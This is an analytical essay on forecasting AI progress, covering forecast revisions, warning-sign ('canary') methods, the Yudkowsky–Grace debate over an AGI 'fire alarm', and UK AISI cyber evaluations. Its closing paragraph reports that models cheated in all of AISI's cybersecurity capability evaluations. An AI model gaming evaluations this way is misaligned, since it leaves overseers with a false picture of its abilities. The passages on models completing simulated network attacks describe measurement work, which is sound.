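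The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts almost entirely from averages. In 2025, it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numerical predictions with what had happened and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, AI would take over AI research and become superintelligent between late 2027 and mid-2029. By July 2026, a preliminary update had raised the figure to about 75%.

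A single famous result has very little influence under this method, because the pace is an average over many measures. The method also makes the size of each revision easy to check, but it can take into account only what the scenario quantified.

In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made his forecasts more cautious after GPT-5 appeared and performance had risen only somewhat faster than before. He had thought that much larger training runs might produce a jump that year. Anyone who would treat a jump as evidence of faster progress has to treat its absence as evidence against it, but forecasters less often announce revisions prompted by the absence of a jump.

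The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is the clearest example of someone revising a forecast because of solved problems. Earlier in 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was how fast AI had advanced in mathematics. OpenAI had released hundreds of results by then, so he was responding to many solutions rather than one. The weak point in his argument is the step from mathematics to other fields, because a proof is much easier to check than most expert work.

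These four cases don't show which kind of evidence leads to better forecasts, because the forecasters were predicting different things and most of the dates they gave are still in the future.

### Were the revisions too small?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored his own and other people's forecasts against 18 months of results. In August 2025, he predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% by the end of 2026. It was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He predicted 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, by the same date, but AI reached 53% a year early. Most other panellists predicted lower scores than he did on both benchmarks.

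Todd found the same pattern with open problems. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving such a problem was about 2054. According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

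Todd gives two reasons for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster rate would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also underestimated small early gains in benchmark scores. When a score grows exponentially, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it like going from 10% to 12%.

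The first of these was not necessarily a mistake. Suppose AI can do five-hour tasks, and a forecaster thinks this length is equally likely to double every seven months or every four months. After a year, the slower rate gives about 16 hours and the faster one gives 40. A forecast of 25 hours is a sensible compromise, even though it will miss whichever trend holds. It becomes an error only if the forecaster keeps forecasting a value between the two after the evidence has shown which rate is right.

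Scoring forecasts before their deadline also makes underestimates easier to find. A prediction of 32% by December 2026 fails as soon as a model scores 80%, while a prediction that is too high can't fail until December. For example, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, but nobody could count it as a miss in October. This bias can't explain errors as large as 32% against 94%, though it could make a mixed record look one-sided.

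If people revised by the right amount, their later forecasts would be too high about as often as too low. After the o3 announcement, forecasts for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified were too high, which suggests that people can overreact to a striking result. The panel's forecasts from 2025, Cotra's from January 2026 and the panel's METR forecasts from that spring were all too low. A run of errors in one direction usually means that people are revising too little. However, these forecasts overlap in time and depend on the same few companies' models, so a single unexpected acceleration could have made them all too low.

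The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis are harder to explain that way, because they still pointed to about 2035 after the results of September and October. If the chance of a solution is the same every year, a median nine years away implies only about a 7% chance in the next twelve months.

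## Choosing milestones in advance as warning signs

Most forecasters decide what a milestone means after it has happened. Experts could instead agree in advance which first solutions should count as warnings and what advance each would predict. This would keep them from picking out the most striking success in hindsight, and anyone could check whether the predicted advance followed.

### The canary method

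*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2024) describes a method, first published in 2021, for finding early signs of major advances in AI. The title refers to the canaries coal miners once took underground because bad air affected the birds first. The method relies on the idea that some abilities are prerequisites for many others.

The method starts with experts listing milestones on the way to the advance in question. Few people know what human-level AI would require, so the organisers ask machine learning researchers about the limits of the methods they use every day, and psychologists about human abilities that machines lack. Overcoming each limitation then becomes a milestone.

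Next, the experts draw a map in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes further progress on B possible. They can draw separate maps and merge them in a guided discussion, or draw one together and vote where they disagree.

Finally, they choose as canaries the milestones with many outgoing arrows, which would unlock many later abilities, and the bottlenecks, which are the only way to reach something important.

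Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with AI that matches an average adult on the mental skills needed for economically relevant work. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts but drew the map themselves. They identified three candidate warning signs from it: the ability to represent a thing's features separately so that they can be recombined, flexible memory, and the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as number or intention.

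None of the three is a task with a pass mark, so someone would have to choose a test for, say, flexible memory before anyone could record a first solve. A model might pass that test without having much of the ability.

The arrows are also guesses. On the map, handling abstract concepts leads to reasoning about unseen things, which leads to reasoning about causes. If experts were 80% sure of each of these two links, and the links were independent, there would be a 64% chance that both were right.

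Cremer and Whittlestone accept this uncertainty and prefer a low bar for what counts as a canary, because they think missing a warning is worse than raising a false one. That is reasonable if responding to a warning takes few resources, but where jumps are rare, a low bar will produce mostly false alarms.

The method also assumes a delay between the canary and the abilities it unlocks, which Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge may sometimes be very short. This seems especially likely for bottlenecks, because if everything else is ready, removing the last obstacle leaves little time to prepare. Their map has no dates, and they suggest adding timescales in future work. They also warn that a good map of the abilities AI lacks could help developers build them sooner.

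### Etzioni's four canaries

In 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published a list of canaries, or warning signs, based on his own judgment. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reproduces his article with a critic's replies. Etzioni left out games such as Go because he thought the people who framed the problem did most of the work in those successes. He also left out the full Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation, because he thought passing it would mean human-level AI had already arrived.

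| Canary | What would count | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating learning problems | AI sets its own learning goals, gathers data and adjusts to feedback | Unclear, because the article gives no test |
| Self-driving cars | Driving at human level | Reached in some cities, but not on all roads |
| AI doctors | Matching doctors across many tasks and unexpected situations | Unclear, for the same reason |
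| Limited Turing tests | A substantive conversation on a rich topic | Reached |

Waymo's driverless taxis crash less often than human drivers where they operate, but California has barred them from its freeways. Whether they have reached the milestone of "human-level driving" depends on how many kinds of road it has to cover. The advances in mathematics didn't depend on driving, so someone who waited for cars to drive everywhere before worrying about other abilities would have had no warning of them.

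The conversation canary was a better warning sign. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within four years AI had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But this is one success from a list of four, and Etzioni didn't predict what would follow or when.

He also tested the wrong system, since a popular product can be well behind the best research system. He told Amazon's assistant Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa replied, "I don't know that one." This was a version of a *Winograd schema*, a question that depends on working out what a word such as "it" refers to. A reader commented on the *Response* that OpenAI's GPT-2 had already raised the best language model score on these questions from 63% to 71%, which closed more than a quarter of the gap to the human score of about 92%.

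Etzioni expected "ample time" between the first dead canary and human-level AI, enough to design off-switches and agree on limits. The critic agreed that most of the items would be real signs, but thought they would appear only when human-level AI was very close, too late to begin preparing. The list can't settle the disagreement because it includes no estimate of how soon human-level AI would follow each canary.

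### Narrow routes to a named task

Anyone who had chosen reading medical scans as a sign that AI doctors were near would have given the warning too early. Etzioni wrote that by 2020 AI could already analyse medical images with superhuman accuracy. Specialists train for years to do this, but a program can learn it from labelled images alone, without learning to interview a patient, weigh complications or consult a colleague.

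Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that nobody knows how much general ability a task requires until something performs it. The first impressive tasks that AI completes therefore tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated.

Suppose experts name ten tasks that look equally hard, but whose true difficulties follow a bell curve. The easiest will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean difficulty, and it will probably be solved first. The fifth or sixth task to be solved will be much closer to the mean. Waiting until half the list has been solved before raising the alarm therefore makes a false alarm from one easy task less likely, but it gives a later warning.

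How the system succeeded also matters. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was stronger evidence of general progress than Deep Blue had been, because AlphaGo applied fairly general learning techniques to Go, while Deep Blue mostly showed that chess could be played without them.

### The argument that no milestone will bring agreement

Yudkowsky's main claim is that no event short of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, will make everyone agree that AGI is near.

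Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky attributes this to people's fear of looking foolish. He thinks a fire alarm gets people out because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

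He then gives several reasons why AI will have no such alarm. One is that a technology can seem remote even to its inventors until shortly before it arrives. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother flew two years later. In 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one.

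These cases show that such surprises happen, but not how often. Yudkowsky chose them because the inventors were wrong, and he accepts that many people who said "fifty years" were right.

The date of a breakthrough also depends on what the best-informed project knows, but most people predict it from what they know themselves. Researchers make a related mistake when they judge the future by how hard their work feels today. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate could do in a week what the whole field could barely do with neural networks five years earlier.

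His next premise is that experts who confidently call AGI distant have no real model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of leading researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away dishes without breaking them, and the other named a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, where a recent result had been 50% to 60%. A few months later, a new method reached about 70%.

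He also cites a survey in which researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 44 years. Others, asked about every *occupation*, gave the same chance within 121 years. A reader's less damning explanation is that the second group had first estimated dates for a series of increasingly difficult occupations, and may have made the last date later to stay consistent.

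The last premise is that people can always explain a feat away by saying the task was easier than it looked. Since this is sometimes true, every sign will be open to dispute. Yudkowsky concludes that people who plan to wait for a clear signal before starting work on AI safety will start too late or never start.

Milestones can still be informative under this argument. He compares them to smoke, which he considers better evidence of fire than an alarm. A first solve could therefore be a good leading indicator without convincing most people.

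### Grace's reply

Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, agrees with about half of this but doubts that people need a fire alarm or that fire alarms work the way Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment, people sitting with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. She thinks real alarms help mainly by alerting people who haven't noticed the fire, by giving evidence that doesn't depend on one person's judgment, and by carrying the authority of whoever installed them.

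Her second argument is that people have acted on other dangers without any single event that convinced everyone. Scientists and governments did so with damage to the ozone layer and with the risks of recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A few people became worried, investigated and persuaded others. Grace expects concern about AI to grow in the same uneven way. She thinks it will grow more slowly than it should because people dislike looking afraid, but she doesn't expect total paralysis.

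She also isn't certain that groups are the ones making the mistake. They may sometimes be right to stay calm, and people alone may sometimes overreact.

Grace also points out that people build fire alarms. An institution can decide in advance what it will do when a threshold is crossed, before making the rule would look like panic. This is probably the best use for a canary, because the commitment can work even if people still disagree about what the milestone means.

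Yudkowsky and Grace disagree mostly about whether effective action requires near-universal agreement. Yudkowsky also expects people's uncertainty to stay much the same until very near the end, while Grace expects evidence and opinion to keep changing.

### After the milestones of 2025 and 2026

*What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad as a typical candidate, if people had widely agreed in advance on what it would mean, but they hadn't. It also notes that AI has passed older proposed thresholds, including chess, Go, the Turing test and driving, without convincing most people that AGI was imminent. When two companies' models reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, Epoch AI concluded that the result had revealed little.

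Yudkowsky imagined sceptics in the final years before AGI pointing out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a sensible conversation. AI had done both by October 2026. His essay predicts that sceptics will move on to whatever AI still can't do, which makes the prediction hard to refute before AGI arrives.

His expectation that uncertainty would stay much the same has held up less well. Some forecasters, such as Dwarkesh Patel, changed their views a lot during 2026, but most members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had changed theirs little by the spring, before AI solved its most famous problems.

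Without an agreed alarm, Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and the institute had studied more than 30 advanced systems by the end of 2025. This supports Grace's claim that institutions can act under uncertainty, but it doesn't show that they are acting fast enough.

Thresholds chosen as warning signs also have the weakness that whoever sets them can change them later. OpenAI changed its system for rating its models' risks in April 2025, partway through a year in which forecasters were predicting those ratings. A threshold is a more trustworthy warning if the developer whose model might cross it can't change it.

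### First completions in official monitoring

Government testers choose their tasks before a model attempts them and usually know how many attempts they ran, so a first completion in their tests should be easier to interpret than one a company announces. How much readers can learn still depends on what the testers publish.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, records that in 2025 the institute tested the first model able to complete at least one expert-level cybersecurity task, which typically requires a person to have more than ten years of experience. The text gives no success rate for this result, but it reports that average success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in late 2023 to 50%.

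AISI generally ran each task ten times per model. A model with 5% reliability on a task has a 40% chance of completing it at least once in ten attempts, so "able to complete" could mean that a model succeeds rarely or reliably. AISI adds that its results are not a forecast.

The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, listed the first completion among its headline findings, again without a success rate or number of attempts. It also lowered the stated experience requirement for the task from more than ten years to "up to 10 years".

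By May 2026, AISI was reporting how often models completed its simulated cyberattacks. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes two long simulations of attacks on small, undefended networks. A new version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in three of ten.

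Readers can use these counts to judge the uncertainty. Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and the difference between the two models on the first simulation could easily be due to chance. AISI also reports how many of that simulation's 32 steps models completed on average, so readers can see progress before any model finishes.

These completions were not clearly a leading indicator. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The expert-level completion came before the revision, but the new estimate covers the whole period since late 2024, so the faster growth may have started before the completion. In spring 2026, the same models completed the simulations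 and raised the average above its trend.

The simulations were more useful than the ordinary tests for measuring further improvement. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, so their average scores could hardly rise. The second simulation was completed in three of ten attempts, so scores on it could still rise a lot.

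Differences in token budgets complicate the comparison. AISI limited each attempt at its ordinary tasks to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, but allowed up to 100 million in the simulations. It found that performance would probably keep improving above 100 million. A first completion may therefore result from a larger budget, and its date is hard to compare with an earlier failure unless the budget is also reported.

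Testers also have to check how a model succeeded. AISI reported on its blog in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cybersecurity capability evaluations. A model that cheats may show a worrying ability, but not necessarily the one the milestone was meant to detect.
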